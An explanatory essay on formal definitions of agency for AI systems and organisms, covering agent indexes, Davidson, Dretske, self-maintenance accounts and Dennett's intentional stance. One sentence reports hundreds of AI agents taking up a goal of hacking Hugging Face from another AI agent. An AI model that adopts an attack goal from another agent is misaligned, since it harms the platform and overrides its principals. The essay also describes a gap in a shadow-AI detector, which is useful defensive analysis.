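# Formal definitions of agency for AI systems and whether they depend on internal representation

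## What a definition of agency has to settle

An agent, in the broad sense shared by philosophy and computer science, takes in information about its surroundings and acts to further some end. Humans are the standard example. Animals, companies, robots and computer programs are candidates too, and researchers disagree about which of these qualify. A formal definition of agency states a condition exact enough to check against a given system, and any system that meets the condition is an agent under that definition. Some proposed conditions concern only what a system does. Others concern how its behaviour would change if the world worked differently, and still others require goals and beliefs inside the system. Much of the disagreement is about whether a definition must require internal representations, which are states inside a system that stand for something else, usually something outside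 it.

### Why the definition needs to be exact

In an economics textbook, the author names the agents at the outset. A firm, for example, sets its price to maximise profit. AI systems often come without such labels. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a system by trial and error against a numerical reward. Designers may build such a system from several components, none of them an agent by itself, and train these in separate phases with different goals. To work out what the whole system has an incentive to do, a safety analyst needs a diagram showing which variables are decisions and which are the objectives those decisions serve. Analysts often assume the diagram, but Kenton and colleagues try to infer it from experiments, without knowing in advance who decides or what they optimise.

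A system's goals matter because they can make the same machine harmless or dangerous. A drone can deliver a pizza or a bomb (Levine, 2026, *Math for AI Safety*). Its beliefs matter too, since a drone delivering a pizza will leave it in traffic if its map marks a highway as the delivery address.

Companies also routinely need to find unlabelled agents. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) deals with unapproved agents that run on language models on company computers. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. The paper defines an agent as software that reaches a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has its own tools, such as a browser or a command shell. The paper's detector checks only for a process that communicates with a model and has a shell among its descendants, so it misses an agent that edits files from inside its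 own process without starting a shell. The definition suits its purpose, but it covers only software built around a language model, and an administrator who found such a program would still not know what goal it had, if any.

### The loose lists in current use

Most working definitions are lists of properties. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, catalogue thirty widely used products. They call existing definitions nebulous and decline either to choose among them or to add another. A product meets their agency criterion if it has all four of these properties to a significant degree:

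- autonomy, so that it performs the majority of tasks independently, though it may rely on the user for critical decisions;
- goal complexity, for which it must reliably make at least three tool calls on its own and work from a high-level description of the task;
- environmental interaction, which requires write access to a computer and the ability to choose tools;
- generality, meaning that it can handle vague instructions and adapt to new tasks.

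They add that words such as "pursue" and "choose" are shorthand for computational processes and attribute no human-like intentionality to the products.

The previous edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), used a different set of four criteria. A system had to reach a goal without precise instructions, affect the world directly, plan over the long term, and act as if pursuing a particular objective. The index excluded systems without a meaningfully higher degree of agency than ChatGPT-4o, a commercial chatbot of the day.

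Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compare seven definitions from computer science, the oldest from 1995, and extract four properties from them: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. They grade systems on each property, so every system gets a profile instead of a yes or no. On their account, agents don't need mental states analogous to those of humans. A robot may find its way around a room and do complex things there without beliefs that resemble a person's beliefs about the room. This leaves open whether the robot must have some representation of the room, even one unlike a human's.

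Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, collects definitions that conflict in practice. The AI company Anthropic defines agents as systems in which language models direct their own processes and use of tools, while the software company LangChain requires only that a language model decide an application's control flow. Bent herself requires at least a lasting effect on the environment, goal-directed behaviour with multi-step planning, and an awareness of the environment's state that persists between interactions. International standards have not removed the difficulty. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) reproduces a standard definition of an AI agent as an automated entity that senses its environment, responds to it and acts "to achieve its goals", but the definition gives no test for what those goals are.

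Lists like these are adequate for deciding which products belong in a catalogue, but they are less useful for the drone, because rating the complexity of a system's goals requires some way of telling what those goals are, and counting tool calls doesn't provide one. Levine, a mathematician writing in September 2026, still treats precise definitions of "goal" and "belief" as work to be done. He notes that in the meantime researchers can measure an AI system's time horizon, the length of task (in the working time of a skilled human) at which the system succeeds about half the time. On software tasks, that figure had reached about sixteen hours by May 2026. It tracks how much a system can do, and measuring it doesn't require defining goals or beliefs.

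### Basic concepts

Kenton and colleagues use a small example that is enough to introduce the vocabulary of decision-making. A mouse starts in the middle of three squares and goes left or right. Ice on the floor makes it slip the opposite way a quarter of the time. There is cheese in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The squares, the ice and the cheese make up the **environment**, the part of the world that the mouse acts on and receives information from. A **policy** is the rule, possibly random, by which a system maps what it has observed to what it does; "always go right" is one. A **utility function** assigns a number to each outcome, higher for outcomes that one takes the system to prefer. Here it gives 1 for getting the cheese and 0 for missing it. Going right then has an expected utility of

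$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70,$$

against 0.30 for going left.

In Levine's general form, a utility maximiser picks the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected value of $u(\tau)$. Here $\pi(a \mid h)$ is the probability that the policy chooses action $a$ after the history $h$ of everything the system has seen and done, and $u(\tau)$ is the utility of a complete course of events $\tau$. The expectation is taken over the futures that the agent's own model of the world predicts, and that model can be wrong. The calculation for the mouse used the true odds, but a mouse with mistaken odds might expect to do best by going left. The definition therefore already involves beliefs, but it doesn't specify whether the odds must be stored in the mouse's brain.

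An **internal representation** is a state inside a system that stands for something and that the system uses for that reason. For example, a rat looking for food in a maze has one if a pattern of its brain activity varies with the food's position and guides the rat's turns. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews the notion across neuroscience, computer science and philosophy. On the most permissive usage it describes, any internal state that carries information about something represents it, so a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. Stricter usages require that the information bear on the system's goals, that it be in a format the system could exploit, or that it affect what the system does. A brain or a network might meet the first two requirements but not the third, if it contains highly relevant information in a convenient format but doesn't use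 it.

The **content** of a representation is what it presents as true or as something to bring about. Its **reference** is its relation to the thing in the world it is about. Levine's drone has a map on which one symbol refers to a stretch of highway. The symbol's label has the false content that this place is the delivery address. The label is descriptive, like a belief, while the drone's instruction to take the pizza to the address is directive, like a goal.

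Cases of error show that the information a state carries is not enough to determine its content. Baker and colleagues describe a person wearing prism glasses that flip the incoming image, who reaches left for an object on the right. The mistake seems to come from a misrepresentation, but the person's visual states carry just as much information about the scene as those of someone without the glasses. The amount of information therefore cannot explain why this person's states are wrong. A related problem arises with a well-known type of cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a darker one. Its response correlates with an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects, and an element of visual texture. Theories of reference are attempts to determine which of these, if any, the response is about.

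### Six test cases

The first of six useful test cases for a definition is a falling stone. It ends up on the ground from almost any starting point. Gravity and the shape of the terrain account for its path, and no part of the stone registers where it is.

The second example, from Kenton and colleagues, is a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. It reduces the flow of water as well as anything could, but nobody chose it for that purpose, and the same rock would let water past if the pipe were wider.

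A thermostat is more complicated. It has a sensor and switches a heater on or off according to the reading. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a thermostat that keeps a room between 19 and 25 °C. Unlike the rock, the thermostat has a designer who built it to do this. In Levine's example, someone wires the thermostat's output to an air conditioner instead, so whenever the temperature drops, the device lowers it further.

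The fourth case is a game-playing network that does no search. Chess programs traditionally examine many possible continuations before choosing a move. The developers of the chess program Leela Chess Zero trained its network to imitate the results of such a search, and the network can then choose a move in a single pass, without searching. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) estimate that such networks reach up to human master strength, and they think the evidence does not support calling them "grandmaster" level. One of these networks, from *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), has a rating of 2895 against humans in fast online games but, as Miłosz and colleagues point out, only 2299 in a tournament of chess engines.

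Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) decomposed Leela's network into simpler features in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. One feature identified the opponent's knights without error in their sample. Another responded to squares from which the opponent's queen threatened checkmate. It was right in 67% of the instances checked but detected only a tenth of such threats. Miłosz and colleagues also cite evidence of learned look-ahead to later moves. So "no search" describes the program around the network, and leaves open whether something like a search takes place within the single pass.

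The fifth case is a trained policy with frozen weights. Weights are the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and freezing them means training has stopped. A robot with a frozen policy still reacts to what its camera shows, but the rule connecting images to movements stays the same, even if someone swaps its left and right motors. If the motors had been swapped during training, training would probably have produced a different rule. The chess network is normally frozen too, but the robot is a useful separate case because it shows the contrast between a policy and the process that made it.

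The last example is a language model that acts through tools, such as the coding agent Claude Code. A program extracts actions from the model's output, tools carry them out, and the results go back to the model as input. The model's weights normally stay fixed during a task while its input grows, so the system can change course without retraining. Its goal may come from a user's sentence, but it can also come from another AI system. According to Levine, in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, from another AI agent and not from any human.

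### Three ways to depend on representation

The wording of a definition of agency may make it depend on representation. Bent's third requirement, for example, is "some representation of the environmental state" that influences the system's decisions. The notion of intentional agency in *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) similarly requires states that play the roles of belief and desire. The paper considers the objection that AI systems' outputs are not a reliable guide to stable internal states of that kind. It replies that training could produce such states as a by-product, even if it aims only at reducing error. It also suggests that if one takes seriously Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent, then the stance's usefulness is good evidence of real agency. Whether or not these replies succeed, a definition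 worded like this is incomplete until someone explains what a representation is.

The dependence on representation may instead arise when the definition is applied. Suppose that a system is goal-directed if it chooses sensible means to its goal. This definition doesn't mention representation, but a system may miss its goal because it is mistaken about its surroundings, and whether its choices were sensible then depends on what it took those surroundings to be. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) illustrates this problem with a language model that navigates a grid. The researchers train probes, small classifiers that read information out of the network's internal activity, to reconstruct a map of the grid. They then judge the model's moves against both that map and the real grid. The map shows the model's own beliefs only if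 the internal activity refers to squares of the grid and the model uses it. A successful probe shows that the information is present in readable form, but on the distinctions drawn by Baker and colleagues, this is not yet evidence that the model uses it.

Finally, a definition may imply that agents have representations even if neither stating nor applying it involves representation. In Virgo and colleagues' definition of a good regulator, an observer first marks some of the combined states of a system and its environment as good. The system is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set of good states that the system and environment never leave once they are in it. Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can always interpret such a system as having beliefs about its environment and updating them on what it senses. Defining agency as good regulation would therefore make it a theorem that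 agents have representations of a sort, without requiring a prior theory of reference.

The model that such a theorem delivers may be trivial, and Virgo and colleagues say it belongs to the observer's interpretation as much as to the system. Levine makes a similar reservation about a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt. They show that if a system copes well with enough changes to its environment, an approximate causal model of that environment can be derived from the system's behaviour. The theorem doesn't establish how the system represents that model internally, or whether it does so at all.

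## Philosophical definitions: reasons, causes and self-maintenance

Philosophers usually define an agent as a being that can act, so they have to explain how actions differ from other events. Most start from the explanation given by Donald Davidson, who began publishing on the question in 1963. His explanation requires an agent to have beliefs and desires. Other philosophers have tried to do without these, mainly so that their definition also covers very simple organisms.

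### The standard theory of action

Davidson and Elizabeth Anscombe held that an event is an action if it is intentional under at least one description. Suppose a woman turns on a light and thereby alerts a burglar she didn't know about. Turning on the light and alerting the burglar are the same event under two descriptions. She intended only to turn on the light, but alerting the burglar is still something she did.

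The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry separates this idea from the standard theory, which adds an account of what makes an event intentional. Mental states must cause the event in the right way and also rationalise it, meaning that they show why it made sense from the agent's point of view. Davidson (1963) took those states to be a desire and a belief. Many philosophers now add intentions as a separate kind of state, because they think long-term planning involves more than desires and beliefs. On the standard theory, an agent is a being organised so that states of these kinds can produce its behaviour in the right way.

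The theory requires a belief and a desire to rationalise the action they cause, and whether they do depends on their content. A desire for a brighter room and a belief that the switch controls the lamp together make sense of flicking the switch. If the woman had believed that the switch controlled a fan, her desire for light would have given her no reason to flick it, even if the same muscles had moved. To apply the theory to a machine, an analyst therefore has to know what the machine's states are about as well as what they cause. The theory assumes that the states have content and offers no method for finding out what it is.

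### Deviant causal chains

Davidson himself described the most troublesome case for the theory. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, so he forms the intention to loosen his grip. The intention unnerves him so badly that his grip loosens. His intention caused the movement he intended, but the loosening was not an action.

In Roderick Chisholm's example, a nephew driving to his uncle's house to murder him accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The nephew did act, since he drove the car, and only the link between his plan and the death was a coincidence. The climber, by contrast, performed no action at all, so his case shows that suitable mental states can cause a suitable movement without any exercise of agency.

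Davidson doubted that anyone could spell out "the right way" in causal terms, and concluded that the theory gives necessary but not sufficient conditions for agency. Alvin Goldman left the matter to empirical science. Others, such as Myles Brand, looked for an extra condition. Brand required the intention to be the immediate cause of the movement, which excludes the climber because his nervousness comes between the two. But a chain of nerve signals connects every intention to every muscle, so Brand needs a principled way to decide which intermediate steps are allowed.

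Christopher Peacocke proposed that the details of the movement must depend on the details of the intention. If the climber had intended to loosen only his left hand, a normal causal chain would have loosened only that hand, but nerves might still have loosened both. John Bishop also required this sensitivity, and he wanted feedback to sustain the movement while it is under way. Sensitivity is a useful criterion because an experimenter can test for it in an artificial system by altering the state that supposedly holds the goal and checking whether the behaviour changes to match. But the experimenter has to know which goal the altered state encodes to tell whether the behaviour matches it.

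### List and Pettit's three conditions

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit keep Davidson's structure but drop most of the human psychology, because they want a definition that a company or a court could meet. On their account, an agent has representational states, which depict how things are in its environment, and motivational states, which specify how things are to be there. It can also act on both, intervening when the environment fails to match the specification. Their example is a small robot that looks for cylinders lying on their sides and sets them upright.

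A thermostat seems to satisfy the same three conditions. Its sensor reading depicts the temperature, its setting specifies the target temperature, and it operates the heater when the two differ. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Jonathan Bennett describes a thermostat that "wants" a warmer room, "thinks" that closing a switch will produce one, and closes the switch. His *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* gives a reason not to take such talk too seriously. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers all of these cases and nothing else. Attributing a desire for food brings together behaviour that would otherwise look unrelated. The thermostat closes its switch by the same mechanism every time, so mentioning a desire adds nothing to a description of the mechanism.

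List has since used a similar notion of agency in *Can AI systems have free will?*, as one of three conditions for free will. Another condition is that the system's intentional states be "difference-making causes" of its actions, so that the actions would not have occurred without them. This is a sensible test of whether a supposed goal affects what the system does, but it doesn't remove the problem of deviant chains. The climber's intention still counts as a difference-making cause, since he would have kept his grip without it.

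### Dretske on meaning as a cause

Fred Dretske raised a different problem, that a state can have a meaning and cause a movement even though the meaning has nothing to do with the movement. In his example, a soprano shatters a glass by singing a word at a high pitch, and the glass would have broken even if the word had meant something else. In a 1990 passage quoted in *It Is What You Think*, Dretske reports that most materialists expect all meaning to be like this. They accept that events in the brain have meanings and effects, but doubt that the meanings help to explain the effects.

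Dretske's answer, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), distinguishes two kinds of cause. When a room cools and a thermostat switches on the heater, the drop in temperature is the triggering cause. The structuring cause explains why cooling switches on a heater in this device, when in another it might ring a bell. In an old-fashioned thermostat, a metal strip bends as the temperature changes, and an electrician has connected it to the heater. The strip indicates the temperature, and on Dretske's theory content develops from this kind of indication. But the connection exists because the electrician understood what the strip indicates and made use of that fact. What the strip means to the thermostat, if anything, does not help explain the connection, so Dretske concludes that the thermostat does not act.

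A rat that learns to press a lever whenever a light comes on is different. Some state in the rat's brain indicates the light, and the reward strengthens the connection between that state and the pressing because the state indicates the light. The rat's own history therefore makes what the state means part of the explanation of why it now moves the paw. In a later paper, *Machines, Plants and Animals: The Origins of Agency* (1999), Dretske denied agency to ordinary machines and to plants because designers or natural selection gave their internal states the effects they have. This definition depends more openly on an account of content than any other in this group, since without one nobody could check whether a state's content explains the behavior.

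### Self-maintenance

Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, points out that philosophers who begin with human intentional action struggle to give a positive account of more elementary forms of agency. One response is to treat the standard theory as an account of one important kind of agency and look elsewhere for a more basic kind.

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, looked for that basic kind. They reviewed definitions from robotics and AI and found that most use words such as "perceive", "act" and "goal" without defining them. They start instead from the idea that an agent does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in a particular environment, and they derive three conditions from it.

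The first is **individuality**, which means the system marks itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. If agency depended on groupings like that, an observer would have to do the grouping. The observer is an agent too, so another observer would have to pick out the first, and so on without end.

**Interactional asymmetry** requires the system to be an active source of what happens between it and its environment. Barandiaran and colleagues considered defining this by energy, but a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work and is still flying somewhere. They also considered statistical measures of influence. These would struggle to tell a person who dives off a cliff from a person who falls off it, because the two trajectories are almost identical. They settled on the idea that an agent modulates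 its own coupling with the environment, and wrote it as

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = F_Q(S,E), \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = G_Q(S,E), \qquad \Delta p = H_T(S).$$

$S$ is the state of the system, $E$ is the state of the environment, and $Q$ is the set of conditions that govern how they affect each other. The first two equations are symmetrical. The third introduces the asymmetry, because $p$ is some of the conditions in $Q$, and the system changes them during an interval $T$. For example, a diver's muscles take her from contact with solid ground into free fall, and gravity then causes the rest of the dive. Barandiaran and colleagues concede that the modeller often decides whether to treat something as a condition or an ordinary variable.

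**Normativity** means that the interaction can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the system itself. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease start in that person's body, but they don't succeed or fail at anything, so they aren't actions. A kitten being warmed by its mother isn't acting either, because although the warmth meets the kitten's need, the mother does the regulating.

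All three conditions follow from a single definition. An agent is a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other to keep going and helps to sustain at least one other. The network needs certain conditions in its environment, and it adjusts its coupling with that environment in ways that help maintain some of its own processes. The norm is therefore whatever the network needs to continue. The definition doesn't mention beliefs or desires, and one can apply it without knowing what any internal state refers to. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) has since extended the approach into an account that runs from self-maintaining protocells to human autonomy.

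### Burge's primitive agency

Tyler Burge (2009), in *Primitive agency and natural norms*, also separates agency from representation, but he doesn't base his definition on self-maintenance. He defines primitive agency as coordinated behaviour by a whole organism that serves a function for the organism and comes from its central behavioural capacities. A paramecium, a single-celled organism that swims by beating the hairs on its surface, is an agent in this sense. Digestion isn't an action, because a subsystem carries it out, and neither is being swept along by a current. Under Burge's natural norms, an organism can feed or flee well or badly, given its needs, without representing any standard for doing so.

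Pollon (2019), in *Agency in the Natural World*, argues that this account is trivial because no observation could refute it. The problem is the phrase "central behavioural capacities". Pollon considers whether central behaviour could be behaviour that the cell nucleus unifies, or behaviour that the central nervous system unifies, and rejects the account. He agrees with Burge that a definition for biology should not mention representation, since nobody yet knows which organisms have it. He instead proposes "utopic behaviour", in which an organism moves towards the best overall place for it, given several features of its surroundings that often compete. An experimenter can test for this behaviour by making the features conflict.

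### A bacterium in a sugar gradient

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims in fairly straight runs, interrupted by tumbles that leave it pointing in a random direction. Its receptors respond to the change in sugar concentration over the last few seconds. The cell tumbles less often when the concentration is rising, so it drifts towards the sugar without steering. Barandiaran and colleagues observe that the cell has no access to its own position, only to a signal that gets stronger or weaker.

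Under the standard theory the bacterium is not an agent, because a belief in Davidson's sense has to combine with a desire as a premise in practical reasoning, and nothing in the cell does that. Its chemical record of recent concentrations could be called a belief that sugar is increasing only in a looser sense. Fulda objects that if agency presupposes cognition, biologists have to call bacteria either automata or thinkers. Bacteria are too adaptive to be automata, and they lack the open-ended response to reasons that being a thinker implies. He defines agency as the capacity to respond to affordances, which are the opportunities and threats that an organism's surroundings present.

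List and Pettit's conditions give an unclear result. The receptors might represent changes in concentration, but no part of the cell specifies a target sugar level. An interpreter could say that the whole arrangement embodies a preference for more sugar, but the bacterium would still have a weaker claim to agency than the thermostat, which has a setting. Dretske's test excludes both. Natural selection, rather than learning by the individual cell, connected the bacterium's receptors to its motor, so what the receptor state means doesn't explain its effect in the way Dretske requires.

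Barandiaran and colleagues count the bacterium as an agent, the only one of the five systems in their table to pass all three tests. It produces its own membrane and drives its own movement, which helps to keep its metabolism going. Chemists have made oil droplets that also travel along chemical gradients but don't rebuild themselves, so the path alone would not distinguish them from bacteria. However, the bacterium in the table is described as one whose metabolism influences its swimming. Julius Adler reported in 1969 that *E. coli* also swims towards some substances that it can hardly metabolise, which suggests that its receptors can guide it whether or not it benefits. Barandiaran and colleagues leave open how to treat adaptive mechanisms that work independently of the rest of the organism, such as reflexes. Whether an actual bacterium counts as an agent may therefore depend on its biochemistry.

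The bacterium's swimming seems to be a clear case of agency on Burge's definition, because the whole cell moves and the movement serves its needs. But a bacterium has no nucleus or nervous system, so the swimming does not qualify if "central" refers to either of these. Pollon's test requires a harder task than following a single gradient. One could put a repellent where the sugar is most concentrated and see whether the cell settles at a point in between.

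### Trained networks and tool-using agents

Davidson thought that beliefs and desires require language, which ruled out the machines of his day as agents. Language models now produce fluent text, so this requirement no longer separates humans from software as clearly. But Davidson held only that belief requires language, so fluency alone would not show that a model has the beliefs its sentences express. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether AI systems count as agents depends on whether one attributes beliefs because they help predict behavior or requires internal states with the right contents.

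Dretske's argument can also separate machines that someone wired from machines that learned. Suppose that, during training of the chess network from the test cases, the feature that detects the opponent's knights came to influence the network's moves because it detects knights. The feature's meaning would then explain its effects, much as in the rat's case. A critic could argue that the engineers play the electrician's role because they chose the training target, but they didn't connect this feature to any move or know in advance that it would exist. Freezing the weights afterwards doesn't change this history, so the robot with a frozen policy could pass too. Determining whether either system passes requires evidence about its training that the finished network alone can't provide.

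In *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper updated in July 2026, Chai and Railton (2025) prefer to assess agency by a profile of seven capacities instead of a single threshold: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning with self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. The capacities form what Chai and Railton call a functional kind, meaning that they work together to let a system pursue a goal over time and through changing circumstances. A sponge larva that swims towards light and finds a place to settle scores low on this profile. So does a robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of a room and starts itself when dust builds up. Both still differ from a grain of sand in a current, even when the movements look alike. Chai and Railton note that people still set most of the goals of current AI systems. Because representation is one of the seven capacities, anyone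 who scores the vacuum cleaner has to decide what makes its map represent the room.

*Agency as a functional kind* (2026), an article in the journal *Mind & Language*, treats only one property as essential to an agent, the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of its actions. It explicitly allows for artificial agents. A chess program that searches through possible continuations seems to qualify almost by construction, while the network without search qualifies only if it looks ahead inside its single pass. The bacterium compares the present with the recent past and apparently models no alternatives, so this definition and that of Barandiaran and colleagues would classify the bacterium and the searching chess program in opposite ways.

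Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti (2023), in *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, criticise the self-maintenance account for still relying on undefined notions such as perception and action. They also base their definition on modelling: an agent is an information-processing system that models its surroundings in preparation for later interactions. They count any categorisation of incoming data as a minimal model, so the definition is very broad. A system of four electrons could qualify, and in principle so could a single electron, if it categorised its surroundings by means of its position and spin. The definition avoids the undefined notions, but it would need a theory of reference to explain why such a categorisation is about the surroundings at all.

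### Whether self-maintenance excludes software

A language model that acts through tools doesn't meet Barandiaran and colleagues' definition of agency. Its weights stay on a disk and don't decay when nobody runs them, so they aren't processes that other processes keep going. The program around the model can stop at the end of a task without failing at anything. The model's goals come from a user, or from training against a target set by its developers, and Barandiaran and colleagues advise against treating a system that only satisfies external norms as a model of agency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy infers that, on this view, artificial systems aren't capable of even minimal agency.

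A critic might say that this reserves the word "agency" for living things. A coding agent can plan a series of steps, detect an error and try something else, and it seems odd to deny it agency while granting agency to a bacterium because it can starve. Where a goal came from also matters little to someone who is in the way of it. Chai and Railton say that external goal-setting is not inherent in agency, but they still count systems with externally set goals as agents.

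Barandiaran and colleagues can fairly answer the charge of stipulation, because they arrived at their conditions from cases such as the tremor and the kitten, which have nothing to do with software. The norm condition also picks out a real difference. When a coding agent deletes the wrong file, the user is worse off, but it is hard to identify anything the program has lost. Barandiaran and colleagues state that being alive is sufficient for agency but not necessary, so the definition does not require metabolism, although the encyclopedia's summary suggests that it does. They allow the self-sustaining network to consist of patterns of neural activity, loops of sensing and moving, or social habits, and they leave open the possibility that robots whose behaviour has to maintain its own organisation could be agents. A program that had to earn the money for the server it runs on would come closer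 to the definition than current products do, especially if its parts stopped working without one another.

So the definition excludes most present software because of how people build it, which could change. But it would exclude a system with purely external norms however competent that system became. That restriction makes sense for finding systems with something at stake for themselves. It is much less helpful for predicting what a capable system will do, because a machine can pursue a goal that someone else gave it as persistently as any organism pursues food. Barandiaran and colleagues present their account as a definition of minimal agency and don't expect it to fit every legitimate use of the word "agency".

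## Agents as systems best predicted by their goals

For many purposes, we need to predict what a machine will do but don't need to know whether it has anything at stake. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) makes prediction the only test of whether a system has beliefs and desires. A system passes if an observer can reliably predict its behavior in many different situations by treating it as a rational agent, and it really has whichever beliefs and desires give the best predictions. For Dennett, passing this test is what makes a system an agent, rather than evidence of some further property.

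### The intentional stance

An observer who takes what Dennett calls the physical stance predicts a system's behavior from what it is made of and the laws of physics. An observer who takes the design stance assumes that the system will work as its designer intended. Most people predict an alarm clock's behavior this way, without knowing whether it contains a spring or a battery. An observer who takes the intentional stance asks what a rational agent in the system's position ought to believe and want, then predicts that the system will do whatever would further those desires if those beliefs were true.

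Dennett gives rules for attributing beliefs and desires to a system. The observer assumes that the system believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. A false belief needs a special explanation, for example that someone normally trustworthy told the system something untrue. For desires, the observer starts with the basic ones, which for a person include food, comfort and survival. The observer assumes perfect rationality at first and lowers the standard where the system falls short. The predictions are often rough. In a typical chess position, the observer can't predict the opponent's exact move but can narrow a long list of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen reasonable ones.

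For a system to count as an agent, the intentional stance must predict its behaviour better than the alternatives do. If correct prediction were enough, anything could count. A lectern, for example, stays where it is, just as it would if it believed it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to remain there. Dennett excludes the lectern because the stance adds no predictive power. Everyone already knew that it would stay put, and the observer chose the beliefs and desires to fit.

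That comparison creates a difficulty because the available alternatives depend on the observer. An engineer who understands a thermostat can predict its behavior without the intentional stance. Robert Nozick imagined Martians who can likewise predict every human movement from the motion of particles. If agency depends on an observer needing the stance, humans would not be agents for these Martians.

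Dennett answers that if the Martians watched a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, they could predict the exact motion of his fingers on the telephone but would miss that countless other finger movements, or a different broker, would have had the same effect on the market. The beliefs and desires of the people involved explain why these physically different events have the same effect. How well the stance would work is a fact that doesn't depend on whether anyone chooses to adopt it.

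### Real patterns

This answer assumes that a pattern can exist whether or not anyone uses it. Dennett (1991) supports the assumption with a simpler case in *Real Patterns*. He printed frames of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety, with alternating groups of ten black and ten white dots forming vertical stripes, and added a different amount of random noise to each. Transmitting a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. A message that describes the stripes and lists the exceptions is shorter when there are few exceptions, but the list grows with the noise until the message is no shorter than 900 bits. On his criterion, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

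Predicting a system from its beliefs and desires can save far more work than this. Dennett's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. In principle, a programmer could arrange the cells into a computer that plays chess. An observer could then predict the next move by calculating the state of trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps, or by working out which move is best for white. The second method sometimes fails, because the chess program is imperfect or stray cells damage the computer, but it saves enough work to justify occasional errors.

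Dennett can therefore answer the charge that agency is a fiction, at least for systems whose behaviour can be described more compactly in terms of a goal. But his answer allows more than one correct list of beliefs for the same system. He describes two observers who interpret the same woman differently. They agree about most of what she will do but disagree on some important occasions. Each treats their own failed predictions as noise, and both predict well over the long run. Dennett holds that there may then be two equally real patterns in her behaviour, with no deeper fact about which beliefs are hers.

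*Real Patterns* doesn't explain how to measure the length of a description in terms of beliefs and desires. Without such a measure, two people who disagree about a borderline system can't settle the question by calculation.

### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the comparison into a calculation. An observer records a system's inputs $x$ and outputs $y$ and considers two kinds of explanation. A device is a rule that maps the inputs and outputs so far to probabilities for the next output. An agent is a goal together with a policy that nearly always takes one of the best actions for that goal.

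Three examples from Dennett show the difference. Someone who explains a falling stone by saying it "wants to reach the ground" still has to explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. For a thermostat, the rule "if it is too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple, so the thermostat is a borderline case. The network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, can choose moves well without any search. Described as a device, it is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but the goal of winning at Go can be stated in one short sentence. By the same reasoning, the chess network without search is an agent, whatever happens inside its single pass.

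To compare whole classes of explanation, Orseau and colleagues average over them. The device mixture $M_d$ and the agent mixture $M_g$ are

$$M_d(y\mid x)=\sum_d w_d\,d(y\mid x),\qquad M_g(y\mid x)=\sum_u w_u\,\pi_u(y\mid x),$$

where $d$ ranges over devices, $u$ over candidate goals, and the weights $w$ in each sum add up to 1. Each term is the probability that the device, or the near-optimal policy for the goal, gives to the outputs that the observer saw. If the observer starts with equal confidence in the two mixtures, Bayes' rule gives

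$$P(\text{agent}\mid x,y)=\frac{M_g(y\mid x)}{M_g(y\mid x)+M_d(y\mid x)}.$$

"Nearly always" means that the agent takes a best action with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and some other action with probability $\varepsilon$. The observer doesn't know $\varepsilon$, so it averages the probability of the observed actions over all values of $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1. If there is only one best action at every step, and the system takes it on all $T$ steps, this average is $1/(T+1)$.

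### The gridworld experiments

Orseau and colleagues tested the model on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right in a small walled maze with four coloured balloons. Each candidate goal is to reach one of the balloons. A device responds to its last action and the kind of cell in front of it. Four possible actions and six kinds of cell give 24 situations, so there are about $10^{14}$ rules that assign one action to each situation. The researchers moved the triangle themselves and computed how well each mixture predicted its path.

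The table gives the negative natural logarithm of the probability that each mixture assigned to the path. Lower is better, and a difference of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| Path | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
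| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Heads for one balloon, then turns towards another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
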